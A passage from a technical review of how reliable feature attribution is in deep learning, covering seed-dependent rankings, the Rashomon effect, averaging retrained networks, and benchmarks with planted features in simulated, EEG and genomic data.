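Chen, An and colleagues extended the method to five source datasets with 862 to 36,834 participants each. The multilayer version first uses the models from the large datasets to improve those for the smaller ones, then combines all their outputs. They tested it on 35 traits in 1,019 young adults and 45 traits in 656 people from a study of ageing. In each dataset, they adapted the models to a few participants and predicted the traits of the rest, repeating this 100 times. All versions of meta-matching predicted much better than both kernel ridge regression and ordinary transfer learning, and using several source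 datasets gave better predictions than using the UK Biobank alone.

Better prediction, which is what these results show, does not guarantee better importance scores. It may still help, since measures that models predict well tend to have more reliable scores. But an attribution for the combined model passes through the network trained on the large dataset, so the scores of the 87,571 connections will largely reflect what that network learned from other people and other traits. If that network had learned to use head movement, every small study that built on it could inherit the error, and the studies would agree with one another.

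## Retraining the network changes the ranking

If a researcher trains a deep network twice on the same patients, the two networks can be equally accurate and still rank the features differently. The difference comes from the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The seed may also set the order of the training examples and which units dropout randomly switches off during training.

### Why equally accurate networks disagree

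Suppose two genes always have the same activity, $x_1=x_2$, and a linear model $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ has to predict an outcome equal to that activity. Any two weights that sum to 1 predict it perfectly. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times the gene's activity. Since the two activities are equal, both weights change by the same amount at every step, so the difference $w_1-w_2$ keeps its random starting value. If the weights start at 0.03 and 0.01, they end at 0.51 and 0.49. With another seed they may end at 0.49 and 0.51, which reverses the ranking of the genes even though their scores hardly change.

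A small sample has a similar effect on features that are not copies of each other. With 60 patients and 1,000 genes, the data constrain a linear model's weights in at most 60 directions. Moving the weights in the at least 940 other directions doesn't change any training prediction, so gradient descent leaves them at the initial values set by the random seed in those directions. Training a deep network is more complicated, but a deep network also has far more weights than a small sample can determine.

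Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that traditional measures of a feature's importance ignore this effect because they rely on a single model. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) shows how much this can matter for decision trees. It compares rankings with Kendall's tau,

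$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of features that two rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and reversed rankings −1. On one dataset, the ranking from the single best tree had a tau of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 good trees. Using the best 100 trees raised it to 0.64.

### The sample's share and the seed's share

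A score $\phi$ therefore varies for two reasons. If $S$ is the training sample, its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\phi)=\text{Var}_S\bigl(E[\phi\mid S]\bigr)+E_S\bigl[\text{Var}(\phi\mid S)\bigr].$$

The first term, the sample's share, is how much the score, averaged over all seeds, changes from one group of patients to another. The second, the seed's share, is how much the score changes between networks trained on the same patients. Researchers can estimate the seed's share by retraining on the same data with different seeds. To estimate the sample's share, they need to retrain on new patients or, as an approximation, on random selections of the existing ones.

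Methods that approximate their scores by sampling, such as KernelSHAP, add a third source of variation, which remains even when the network is fixed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the effect of retraining. On datasets of 392 and 988 people, retraining generally changed the explanations more. On two datasets of about 45,000 people, SHAP's own sampling changed them more. On one of these, two SHAP runs ranked different features first for the same person 43% of the time. We would expect retraining to matter more on the smaller datasets if small samples leave more room for networks to differ. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) similarly reports that changing the network's seed altered importance scores much more than changing the explanation method's seed.

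With very few samples, the random seed can affect the ranking more than the choice of training samples does. Victor (2026), in *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?*, trained networks to recognise heat stress in coral from 90,579 molecular measurements of 13 samples. After 20 rounds of training, each network selected 1,300 measurements by the size of their gradients. Victor measured the agreement between selections with an index that is 0 for random selections and 1 for identical ones. Agreement was 0.00 to 0.06 between networks with different seeds but the same training samples, and 0.13 to 0.30 between networks with the same seed but different, overlapping training samples. The overlap raises the second range, and after such short training the gradients may still have depended heavily on the starting weights.

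A feature's measured importance still depends on the sample, even when every good model for that sample is examined. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) demonstrates this with 500 resampled versions of a simulated dataset. In one version, one feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 among the good models, so a researcher would conclude that a good model does not have to rely on it. In another version, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model needs it.

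### Ten training runs on infected lung cells

*Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics* (Claborne, Flores and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the change in ranking comes from the seed, using two datasets of human lung cells. One has 60 samples, half of them infected with an H1N1 influenza virus. The other has 115 usable samples out of 120, in four classes: three variants of an H7N9 virus and no infection. Both contain measurements of thousands of proteins and hundreds of lipids and metabolites (small molecules from the cell's chemistry). The network has a separate branch for each kind of molecule and combines the branches before its final layers. Each training step uses all the training samples, so only the starting weights and dropout differ between runs. Claborne and colleagues scored the molecules with DeepSHAP.

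In the main experiment, they used the proteins and metabolites from the 60 samples and added 0, 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,500 random noise features to the metabolites. The paper gives a sixth, highest level as 40,000 in one place and 4,000 in another, but the layer sizes it reports fit 4,000. In each of ten runs per level, they trained two networks on the original data with different seeds and one on the data with noise. They then compared the networks' rankings of the original molecules using weighted Kendall's tau, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

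Agreement was generally high but fell steadily as the number of noise features grew. Claborne and colleagues suspect that the networks used some of the noise features to fit the training data, as networks did with decoys in the previous section. They also tried making the metabolite branch larger and the protein branch smaller as they added noise. This made the ranking more stable but the predictions worse when the protein branch started small. When it started large, the ranking was more stable if the branch sizes were kept fixed.

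Single molecules can change rank greatly between runs even when the rankings agree well overall. The eight metabolites with the best average ranks were mostly near the top, but some fell below the median in some runs. Other molecules ranked near the bottom in most runs and near the top in a few. Anyone who had trained only one network could have reported one of these as a discovery. They could not have detected the problem from accuracy, because on the two-class data every run separated the test samples perfectly, although there were only about 15 of them.

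Different runs might have ranked different molecules from the same biological pathway highly, in which case the biological conclusion would still hold. Claborne and colleagues tested this by linking the molecules from each run to entries in Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological functions, and looking for functions that were over-represented near the top. The ten leading functions also tended to differ between runs. Swaps between molecules in the same pathway therefore cannot explain all of the instability, though small differences in score can also change which functions make the top ten.

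The top molecules still predicted well. Claborne and colleagues trained random forests on the top 10% of molecules from each network and measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random case of one class above a random case of another. On the two-class data the average AUC was 0.98 to 1.00, compared with 1.00 for all molecules. On the four-class data it was 0.70 to 0.73, compared with 0.70. Random forests trained on different lists can thus predict about equally well, so good prediction does not show that a list contains the molecules that matter.

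Randomly chosen measurements may work just as well as those selected by attribution. In Victor's coral data, networks trained on 1,300 measurements selected by gradient had an average AUC of 0.927, and networks trained on 1,300 random measurements had 0.936, a difference well within the noise. As in Yap and colleagues' tissue study, the signal may be so widespread that almost any large subset is enough.

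Rankings are sometimes more stable than this. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports how much genes' ranks varied between seeds in an interferon-beta dataset. The typical standard deviation, as a fraction of the whole list, was 0.05 to 0.13 for Integrated Gradients and 0.12 to 0.19 for DeepSHAP, depending on the group of genes. Unrelated rankings would give about 0.28. DeepSHAP, the method Claborne and colleagues used, was the less stable of the two. But even a standard deviation of 0.10 means 200 places in a list of 2,000 genes, so a ranking can be broadly reproducible without having a reliable top 20.

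### A theorem on correlated features

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads turn the example of the two genes into a theorem. Let $\phi_j(f)$ be the global score of feature $j$ in model $f$, and let $j\succ k$ mean that a ranking puts $j$ above $k$. They define three properties:

- **Faithful:** $j\succ k$ whenever $\phi_j(f)>\phi_k(f)$.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
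- **Complete:** the ranking orders every pair of features, without ties.

"Complete" has a different meaning here than in the earlier sections, where completeness meant that the scores sum to the change in output from the baseline.

The theorem assumes that two models, $f$ and $f'$, score a pair of features in opposite orders, so that $\phi_j(f)>\phi_k(f)$ and $\phi_k(f')>\phi_j(f')$. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must order the pair, say $j\succ k$, and a stable one must keep this order for $f'$. But $f'$ gives $k$ the higher score, so a faithful ranking must have $k\succ j$, a contradiction. If the ranking instead has $k\succ j$, the same contradiction arises with $f$.

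Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The proof is very short, so the main question is when its assumption holds. They present the theorem as a result about collinear (strongly correlated) features, but the features also have to be similarly important. In data on 32,581 loans, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, yet their order never became unstable because age was about three times as important. If two features are exactly interchangeable, and the training method treats all features alike, each order should occur half the time. This requires exact ties to have zero probability, which the paper argues only informally.

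For gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the previous ones, Caraker and colleagues derive that one of two features with correlation $\rho$ gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the score of the other. The derivation needs further axioms about how often the trees split on each feature, and it assumes that scores are proportional to the number of splits. At $\rho=0.9$ the formula gives a ratio of 5.3, but in their simulations the ratio of splits was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. They derive no such ratio for neural networks.

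Researchers trained 20 neural networks on 30 measurements of each of 569 breast tumours and scored the features with KernelSHAP. They counted a pair of features as unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. They ran similar tests with XGBoost, a gradient boosting program.

| What changed between runs | Unstable pairs, out of 435 |
|---|---|
| Neural network: seed and data split | 380 |
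| SHAP only: new background of 50 cases | 47 |
| SHAP only: new background of 200 cases | 18 |
| XGBoost: seed and data split | 162 |
| XGBoost: seed only | 102 |

SHAP's sampling explains little of the instability in the neural networks. However, Caraker and colleagues note that they changed the train-test split along with the seed, so the figure of 380 includes the effects of both. Keeping the split fixed removed more than a third of the unstable pairs for XGBoost and might have a similar effect for neural networks.

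Their headline figure, that 68% of 77 public datasets have unstable rankings, also comes from XGBoost, so it is not direct evidence about deep networks. A dataset counted as unstable if even one pair of correlated features flipped more than 10% of the time across 20 models. The share of unstable datasets rose from 35% among those with fewer than 20 features to 93% among the rest, presumably in part because datasets with more features have many more pairs.

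### Averaging over retrained networks

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train $M$ models with different seeds and average each feature's global score. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap between the average scores of two features, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference between their scores from one model to another. Averaging reduces this standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt M$. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the averaged scores are in the wrong order with probability

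$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt M}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. To keep this probability at or below 5%, $\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma$ must be at least 1.645. Squaring and rounding up gives

$$M=\left\lceil 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\right\rceil.$$

With a gap of 0.02 between two features' scores and a standard deviation of 0.05 for the difference, the required number of networks is $2.71\times 6.25\approx 16.9$, which rounds up to 17. A single network would get the order wrong 34% of the time. If the gap were half as large, 68 networks would be needed. The standard deviation of the difference is easy to confuse with that of each score. If each score varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference would have a standard deviation of 0.071, and 34 networks would be needed.

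Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating $\sigma$ and $\Delta$ from five pilot models, but five models give a poor estimate of a small gap, which is when the number of models matters most. For the perimeter and area of the tumours' cell nuclei, the gap was only 0.15 standard deviations, which requires about 120 models. The order of the two still differed between averages of 25 XGBoost models 30% of the time. The reported rate drops to zero for averages of 50, but there were only 50 models, so there was probably only one such average.

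If two features are exactly interchangeable, the expected difference between their attributions is zero, and no number of retrained models is enough to rank one above the other. It is then sensible to report a tie, although the ranking will no longer order every pair of features. A practical rule is to declare a tie whenever the average difference over $M$ models is smaller in magnitude than $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt M$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference across models.

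Averaging over seeds reduces only the variance that comes from the seed. Suppose that the standard deviation of 0.05 in the example combines 0.04 from the seed and 0.03 from the sample ($0.04^2+0.03^2=0.05^2$). Averaging 17 networks trained on the same patients cuts the seed's contribution to about 0.01 but leaves the sample's at 0.03. If the researcher repeated the whole study with new patients, the averaged scores would be in the wrong order about 26% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. Only a larger sample reduces this remaining uncertainty, but the researcher can estimate it by retraining on resampled patients, as *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* recommends.

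The average also describes a family of networks rather than the one in use. If half of the networks rely only on $x_1$ and half only on its copy $x_2$, the average gives each feature a score of one half, although no network uses both. The average is therefore of little use for auditing one network, but it is useful for studying the data, provided the networks do not all share the same error.

Researchers can avoid this mismatch by using the average prediction of all $M$ networks as the model. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy the linearity axiom, so the average of the networks' local scores equals the combined model's local score. Each prediction takes $M$ times as much computation. Researchers can use less computation by instead averaging the weights that a single network passes through during training. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that this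 weight averaging made gradient-based explanations more consistent between seeds.

### Uncertain predictions as a warning sign

Retraining a network many times takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for easier-to-compute signs that an explanation is unreliable. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose using epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little training data, as such a sign. They estimate it from how much predictions vary among the members of an ensemble or, for a single neural network, among 50 runs with dropout switched on.

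One study added small amounts of noise to the inputs and compared the feature rankings before and after. For random forests explained with SHAP, the rankings were much less stable for the most uncertain third of predictions than for the rest. Discarding the more uncertain half of predictions raised the average Kendall's tau between the two rankings from 0.82 to 0.94 on data about bean varieties, but only from 0.74 to 0.78 on wine quality. For neural networks explained with LIME, discarding half of the wine predictions lowered the average tau from 0.75 to 0.73. The link between uncertainty and unstable rankings was also weaker on the smallest dataset, which had 235 training cases, although a warning of instability would be most useful for small datasets.

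These tests measured stability to noise in the input. Uncertainty can fail completely to warn that a ranking will change when the network is retrained. In the example of the two identical genes, all the networks make the same prediction for any given real patient, so the predictions show no uncertainty even though the ranking changes with the seed. High uncertainty is therefore a reason to distrust a ranking, but a ranking can be unreliable without it. Hwang and colleagues also found that SHAP rankings could change substantially between runs even when the model was confident in a prediction, with a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1.

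### Language models

Developers of a large language model usually train it only once, so they cannot see how its explanations would change with another seed. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that, as with smaller networks, two models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input. Even a faithful explanation then depends on which model training happened to produce.

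To argue against post-hoc methods, they cite work by Korznikov and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a language model's internal activity into separate, interpretable features. Autoencoders trained with different seeds produce different sets of features. This variation is closer to the sampling noise in SHAP than to the Rashomon effect, because the language model stays fixed and only the tool that explains it changes.

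Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs and are promoting their own alternative, a model trained to make its predictions partly through a fixed library of concepts with human-readable descriptions. Explanations would be easier to compare across retrained versions because every version would use the same concepts. Two versions could still give a concept different scores, since their weights would differ.

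Direct evidence from language models is limited. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with five different seeds to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They then compared the attention weights of neighbouring words and found that 14.5% of the pairs were unstable. The order of "not" and "bad", for example, flipped 40% of the time. With only five models, a pair counts as unstable if even one model ranks it differently from the rest. On the other hand, all five started from the same pretrained weights, so they probably differed less than models trained from scratch would. Attention weights are also not attribution scores, and Caraker and colleagues call the result preliminary.

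## Weak signals and what benchmarks with known answers found

Random seeds and small samples add noise to every feature's score, and this noise matters most when the real effects are small. Researchers can calculate how strong an effect must be to stand out from the noise. They can also build datasets with known relevant features and check whether attribution methods find them.

### How high a decoy can score

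Suppose that each feature's signed score equals its true value plus normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a researcher ranks the features by absolute score. A decoy's true value is zero, but its absolute score averages

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8\,\sigma.$$

A real feature with a true value of $0.5\sigma$ has an average absolute score of about $0.9\sigma$, hardly more than the decoy's. Averaging absolute scores over many retrained networks does not bring the decoy's score down to zero. Averaging the signed scores before taking the absolute value would remove the part of the noise that comes from the seed.

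To rank first, a real feature has to beat the luckiest decoy. Let $z_1,\dots,z_k$ be the signed scores of $k$ decoys and $M$ the largest of them. For any $t>0$,

$$e^{tE[M]}\le E\left[e^{tM}\right]\le\sum_{j=1}^{k}E\left[e^{tz_j}\right]=k\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because one term of a sum of positive numbers cannot exceed the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $E[M]\le \ln k/t+t\sigma^2/2$. This is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln k}/\sigma$, where

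$$E[M]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}.$$

The limit is $3.0\sigma$ for 100 decoys and $5.1\sigma$ for 500,000. With absolute scores, a decoy can rank high by being very positive or very negative, so $k$ becomes $2k$ and the limits rise to $3.3\sigma$ and $5.3\sigma$. For independent decoys, the actual averages are slightly lower, about $2.7\sigma$ and $4.9\sigma$.

If the score is simply a feature's correlation with the target, $\sigma$ is about $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ cases. A feature with correlation $r$ then reaches the limit when $n$ is about $2\ln(2k)/r^2$:

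| Correlation with the target | Cases needed with 100 decoys | Cases needed with 500,000 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 120 | 310 |
| 0.1 | 1,060 | 2,760 |
| 0.03 | 11,800 | 30,700 |
| 0.018 | 32,700 | 85,300 |

Multiplying the number of decoys by 5,000 requires only 2.6 times as many cases, whereas halving the correlation requires four times as many. Getting into the top 1% is easier than ranking first. With many decoys, the top 1% starts at about $2.6\sigma$, however many there are. These figures are for testing one feature at a time, and a network that fits all the features together may need more data.

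### Weak effects among a few features

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) tested whether attribution methods recover weak effects when there are no decoys. They simulated an outcome as the sum of separate effects from 12 features, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Four features had a coefficient of 0.1 (weak), four had 0.4 (medium) and four had 1 (strong). They trained 200 networks, each on 2,000 simulated cases. For every feature, they measured the correlation between its scores and its true contributions across 1,000 test cases.

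When the effects are linear, a weak feature explains only about 0.2% of the variation in the outcome, but its effect is around four times its standard error, so 2,000 cases are enough to detect it. The networks explained 81% of the variation, close to the maximum of about 82% for a perfect model. When the effects were curved or stepped, the networks explained 60%.

DeepSHAP and expected gradients recovered the weak and medium effects best. Both average over many baselines, and expected gradients does this with Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also did well when the baseline was the average case. Gradient times input tracked the linear effects but was much less reliable on other effects.

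For continuous features, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad had correlations scattered around zero, even for strong effects. Correct gradients can produce this result. If a feature contributes $0.1x$, the correct gradient is 0.1 for every case, so it does not vary with the contribution.

Koenen and Wright then ran a different test. They simulated 20 features, ten of which affected the outcome, and checked whether the ten highest absolute scores for each case belonged to those ten. The plain gradient was now almost perfect on linear effects, even with small training sets. On non-linear effects, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did exceptionally well with limited training data, while a version of DeepSHAP did better with plentiful data. Integrated Gradients with a single baseline did worse than in the first test, probably because an important feature scores near zero whenever its value is close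 to the baseline.

### Many irrelevant features

In *ChaosMining*, Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024) compared saliency (the plain gradient), DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and feature ablation on data they describe as having a low signal-to-noise ratio. They use the term to mean that few features are predictive, not that the effects are small relative to the noise. In their standard regression task, they set the noise in the outcome at only 0.01, so the difficulty came mainly from the number of non-predictive features.

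That task used 15 formulas with one to ten predictive features each, plus 100 irrelevant features and 10,000 samples. The score was the share of a formula's $k$ predictive features that a method ranked in its top $k$. Saliency did best in most settings. All four methods improved when the network predicted better, for example because it had more training data or fewer irrelevant features.

Shi and colleagues also compared each method's scores with the exact values they were meant to estimate, calculated from the formulas. For saliency, these were the true derivatives. Of the three methods tested, Integrated Gradients was the most accurate and saliency the least, even though saliency ranked the features best.

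For their image task, they pasted a photograph of an object from one of ten classes onto a background 49 times as large. The background was random noise or a picture of flowers, and the photograph was in the centre or at a random position. They drew a rectangle around each method's highest-scoring pixels and measured its overlap with the photograph, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy on the ten classes in the second column.

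| Network, background and position | Accuracy | Saliency | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, flowers, centre | 85.6% | 0.767 | 0.645 | 0.658 | 0.857 |
| DenseNet121, flowers, random | 84.2% | 0.681 | 0.599 | 0.608 | 0.400 |
| Vision transformer, flowers, centre | 52.5% | 0.671 | 0.364 | 0.485 | 0.752 |
| Vision transformer, noise, centre | 48.1% | 0.085 | 0.148 | 0.117 | 0.369 |
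| Vision transformer, flowers, random | 22.6% | 0.178 | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.097 |
| AlexNet, flowers, centre | 10.0% | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.021 |

AlexNet classified no better than chance, and every attribution method failed on it. A rectangle around the entire picture would get an overlap of about 0.02. Passemiers and colleagues also found that attribution quality depended on the network in their tests with decoys. However, a network's accuracy is only a rough guide to the quality of the attribution scores. On centred photographs, the vision transformer was about equally accurate with flower and noise backgrounds, but saliency's overlap was 0.671 with flowers and 0.085 with noise.

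Feature ablation probably did well on centred photographs because Shi and colleagues divided each picture into a grid of 49 squares and removed one square at a time, and a centred photograph exactly fills the middle square. Photographs at random positions lay across several squares, and for DenseNet121 on flowers the overlap fell by more than half.

In the audio task, one of ten channels contained a spoken word and the others contained noise or animal sounds. An even split would put 10% of the total attribution score on the speech channel. Saliency put 46% to 81% there, depending on the network and the background, compared with 14% to 44% for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients may have scored low partly because the researchers used 10 points along the path, while Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300. When the speech moved between channels from one recording to the next,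 no network learned the task, so the attribution methods could not be meaningfully tested.

Shi and colleagues also used the scores to remove decoys, by repeatedly training a network and dropping the lowest-scoring half of the features. On five of the formulas, this found more of the predictive features than the same procedure with linear models, support vector machines or decision trees, though it took longer. Each round leaves fewer decoys that could outscore a real feature, but a weak feature that scores in the lower half in an early round is permanently removed.

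### Noisy brain recordings

In the simulation by Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, the signal itself was weak. EEG is the recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They simulated one-second recordings from 62 electrodes and trained convolutional networks on three tasks:

- **Location:** did the signal come from the left or the right half of the brain?
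- **Timing:** which of four brief deflections did the recording contain? They differed in timing, direction or source.
- **Frequency:** in which of four frequency bands did a burst of activity occur?

They added noise at five levels. At −3.5 decibels the signal has 45% of the noise's power, and at −23 decibels it has 0.5%. The networks' accuracy fell as the signal weakened, but it stayed above chance:

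| Signal-to-noise ratio | Location (chance 50%) | Timing (chance 25%) | Frequency (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 dB | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| −12 dB | 94.3% | 95.4% | 84.5% |
| −16 dB | 87.8% | 90.2% | 70.1% |
| −19 dB | 82.1% | 84.9% | 57.1% |
| −23 dB | 71.7% | 73.7% | 42.0% |

The networks could learn such weak signals because they had many examples, 40,000 in the timing task.

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal compared twelve attribution methods. For timing and frequency, they measured the share of the total attribution score that fell where the signal was. For location, they compared the scores with the signal's true pattern across the scalp, because a signal from one source reaches every electrode. They also randomised the training labels or the network's weights and checked whether the scores changed.

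DeepLIFT did best overall, closely followed by LRP and gradient times input. It was the most accurate method for timing and frequency, and its maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised either the labels or the weights. GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, was among the most accurate methods for location, but its accuracy dropped quickly when the signal was weaker than −19 decibels. Saliency often found the signal, but its maps barely changed after either randomisation, a warning sign that the next section examines.

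DeepLIFT's advantage over saliency in the timing task may arise because the classes differ in when a deflection occurs, with one class having it at 60 milliseconds and another at 900. A network that distinguishes them has to use the signal at both times. Its gradient can therefore be large at 900 milliseconds even for a recording with no deflection there, because adding one would change the prediction. Multiplying by the input, or by its distance from a baseline, lowers the score where the recording is nearly flat. This should help less as noise grows, because noisy recordings are rarely flat.

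### Weak effects in a very large sample

These simulations do not show whether attribution can find weak effects among hundreds of thousands of real measurements. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, tested this by predicting height from more than 500,000 genetic variants in about 300,000 UK Biobank participants. Each variant is coded as 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies of the rarer version a person carries. Many variants affect height, most of them very slightly, so the signals are weak, though the sample is not small.

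To measure recall, they added 400 artificial variants that they had constructed to be related to height, 100 of each kind:

- **Additive:** each copy changes height by about the same amount.
- **Dominant:** one copy has about the same effect as two.
- **Recessive:** only two copies have an effect.
- **Epistatic:** two variants matter in combination, and each has almost no relation to height on its own.

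The target correlations with height ranged from 0.018 to 0.070, so even the strongest explained about 0.5% of the variation in height. The training set contained roughly 260,000 people, about three times the 85,300 that the first table gives for a correlation of 0.018. In a sample of 1,000, a correlation of 0.018 would be about half the size of the noise.

To measure precision, they trained another network on the real variants and an equal number of decoys, which they made by shuffling real variants between people. If real variants without any effect score as highly as decoys do, the number of decoys in the top list estimates the number of false discoveries among its real variants:

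$$\text{precision}=1-\frac{\text{decoys in the top list}}{\text{real variants in the top list}}.$$

They tested saliency, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, each with and without SmoothGrad. The last three gave nearly identical results, so the table shows only Integrated Gradients of those three. The table also includes a conventional genome-wide association study, which tests one variant at a time with a linear model. All figures are for the top 1% of features, where a random ranking would have a recall of 0.01 and a precision of about 0.

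| Method | Additive recall | Dominant recall | Recessive recall | Epistatic recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Saliency with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Association study | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

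Every method found all the additive variants. The networks also found about a fifth of the epistatic variants, which the association study missed completely, so the networks had learned some real interactions. Recessive effects were hard to find even in this sample, probably because they show up in so few people. If the rarer version makes up 10% of all copies, only 1% of people carry two, or about 2,600 people in the training set.

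SmoothGrad raised recall by an average of 0.16 and precision by an average of 0.06 across the four methods, but saliency's scores hardly changed. Reynolds and Pan attribute the gains from smoothing to reduced noise in the gradients. If that were the main reason, saliency should have improved too, because it consists only of gradients.

The baseline, which set each variant to its most common value, is a more likely explanation. Only 10% to 14% of people carried a given dominant variant, so at least 86% matched the baseline there. Integrated Gradients gave them a score of zero for that variant, which lowered its average. SmoothGrad adds noise, so even these people differ from the baseline and get a nonzero score. This would explain why smoothing raised the recall of dominant variants from 0.39 to 0.99.

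Precision fell as the lists got longer. For saliency, it was 0.92 in the top 1%, 0.51 in the top 10% and 0.36 in the top 20%. A variant counted as correct if it was associated with height, whether or not it affected height. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a variant with no effect on height is also associated with height if it sits next to a causal one, and comparison with the decoys cannot show that it is non-causal.

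To measure stability, Reynolds and Pan trained ten networks with different seeds and divided the standard deviation of each variant's score by its mean. The median ratio was 0.38 for saliency and 0.41 to 0.46 for the other versions. The absolute value of pure normal noise would give 0.76, so the scores were more stable than noise. But all ten networks were trained on the same data, so they shared any noise from the sample.

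Saliency had the highest combined score for recall, precision and stability, at 0.66. The other methods scored about 0.64 with SmoothGrad and 0.53 without it. Saliency's lead over the smoothed methods is too small to mean much, because recall and precision each came from a single trained network. The smoothed methods had slightly higher recall than saliency, finding 10 more of the 400 artificial variants.

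### Why the studies disagree about the best method

Saliency performed best in *ChaosMining* and in the height study, but it failed the first of Koenen and Wright's tests and the randomisation checks on brain recordings. Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers measured success. Gradients do well when the task is to list the features that matter, and badly when the scores have to match each feature's contribution to a particular prediction. Koenen and Wright got both results from the same kind of simulation by changing only the task.

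The studies also differ in whether features are aligned, meaning that a given input represents the same thing in every sample. A genetic variant is always in the same column, so averaging over thousands of people reinforces its score. In a brain recording, a burst can start at a different moment each time, so a method has to find it again in every sample. In *ChaosMining*, moving the photographs to random positions lowered most methods' scores and the vision transformers' accuracy.

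Reliability also depends on how well the network learned, since every method fails on a network that predicts no better than chance. The methods' ranking can also change with the amount of training data, as when a version of DeepSHAP overtook the gradients on non-linear effects.

The ranking of methods can reverse with the type of data. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), Siegel, Cole and colleagues applied the same software to about 45,000 brain scans and to ordinary photographs. SmoothGrad was the most accurate method on the scans, while LRP highlighted many unrelated regions and GradCAM often missed the right one. On the photographs, LRP and GradCAM did well and SmoothGrad did worse. Siegel and colleagues suggest that LRP and GradCAM suit objects with sharp edges, whereas the relevant features in brain scans are often subtle and diffuse.

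Across the benchmarks, no method found features that the network had not learned, and simple effects were the easiest to recover. Every method found the additive variants, and most did better on linear effects than on curved ones. The plain gradient is a sensible first choice for listing the features that matter across a group of patients, provided that the features are aligned and on comparable scales. Methods with a well-chosen baseline are better for explaining how much each feature contributed to one patient's prediction. Most genomic studies rely on a single method and report only isolated successes, according to Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) in *Position*, so a poor match between method and question could easily go unnoticed.

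### What simulated data leave out

Simulated features are usually simpler than real ones. Koenen and Wright used no correlated features and no interactions. The artificial variants in the height study had no neighbours that were inherited with them, so there were no similar inputs among which the network could divide their weight. Real variants do have such neighbours, so attribution may recover them less well than the table suggests. The simulated brain recordings lacked many artefacts found in real ones, such as those from muscles and eye movements. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) worked on making simulated DNA data more realistic for this kind of comparison in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*.

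The known answer may also differ from what the network uses. In the brain simulation, noise from one source reaches many electrodes, so the network could use an electrode with little signal as a suppressor, to cancel noise in the others. A method that faithfully gave that electrode a high score would then do worse on the benchmark.

Siegel and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using real, unaltered scans and constructing only the target. They adjusted a measurement of one brain region, such as its volume, so that it was specific to that region, and trained a network to predict it. When they removed the region from the scans, the network's predictions lost almost all their accuracy, which confirms that the signal was in that region. The network may still have used other regions to cancel noise.

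None of these benchmarks reproduces a typical small medical study. Even Koenen and Wright's test of weak effects used 2,000 cases, far more than most clinical studies have. In the earlier example with 60 patients and 1,000 decoys, the strongest chance correlation was about 0.43, or 6 to 24 times the correlations that Reynolds and Pan gave their artificial variants.

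## Tests that randomise the network or plant a known cue

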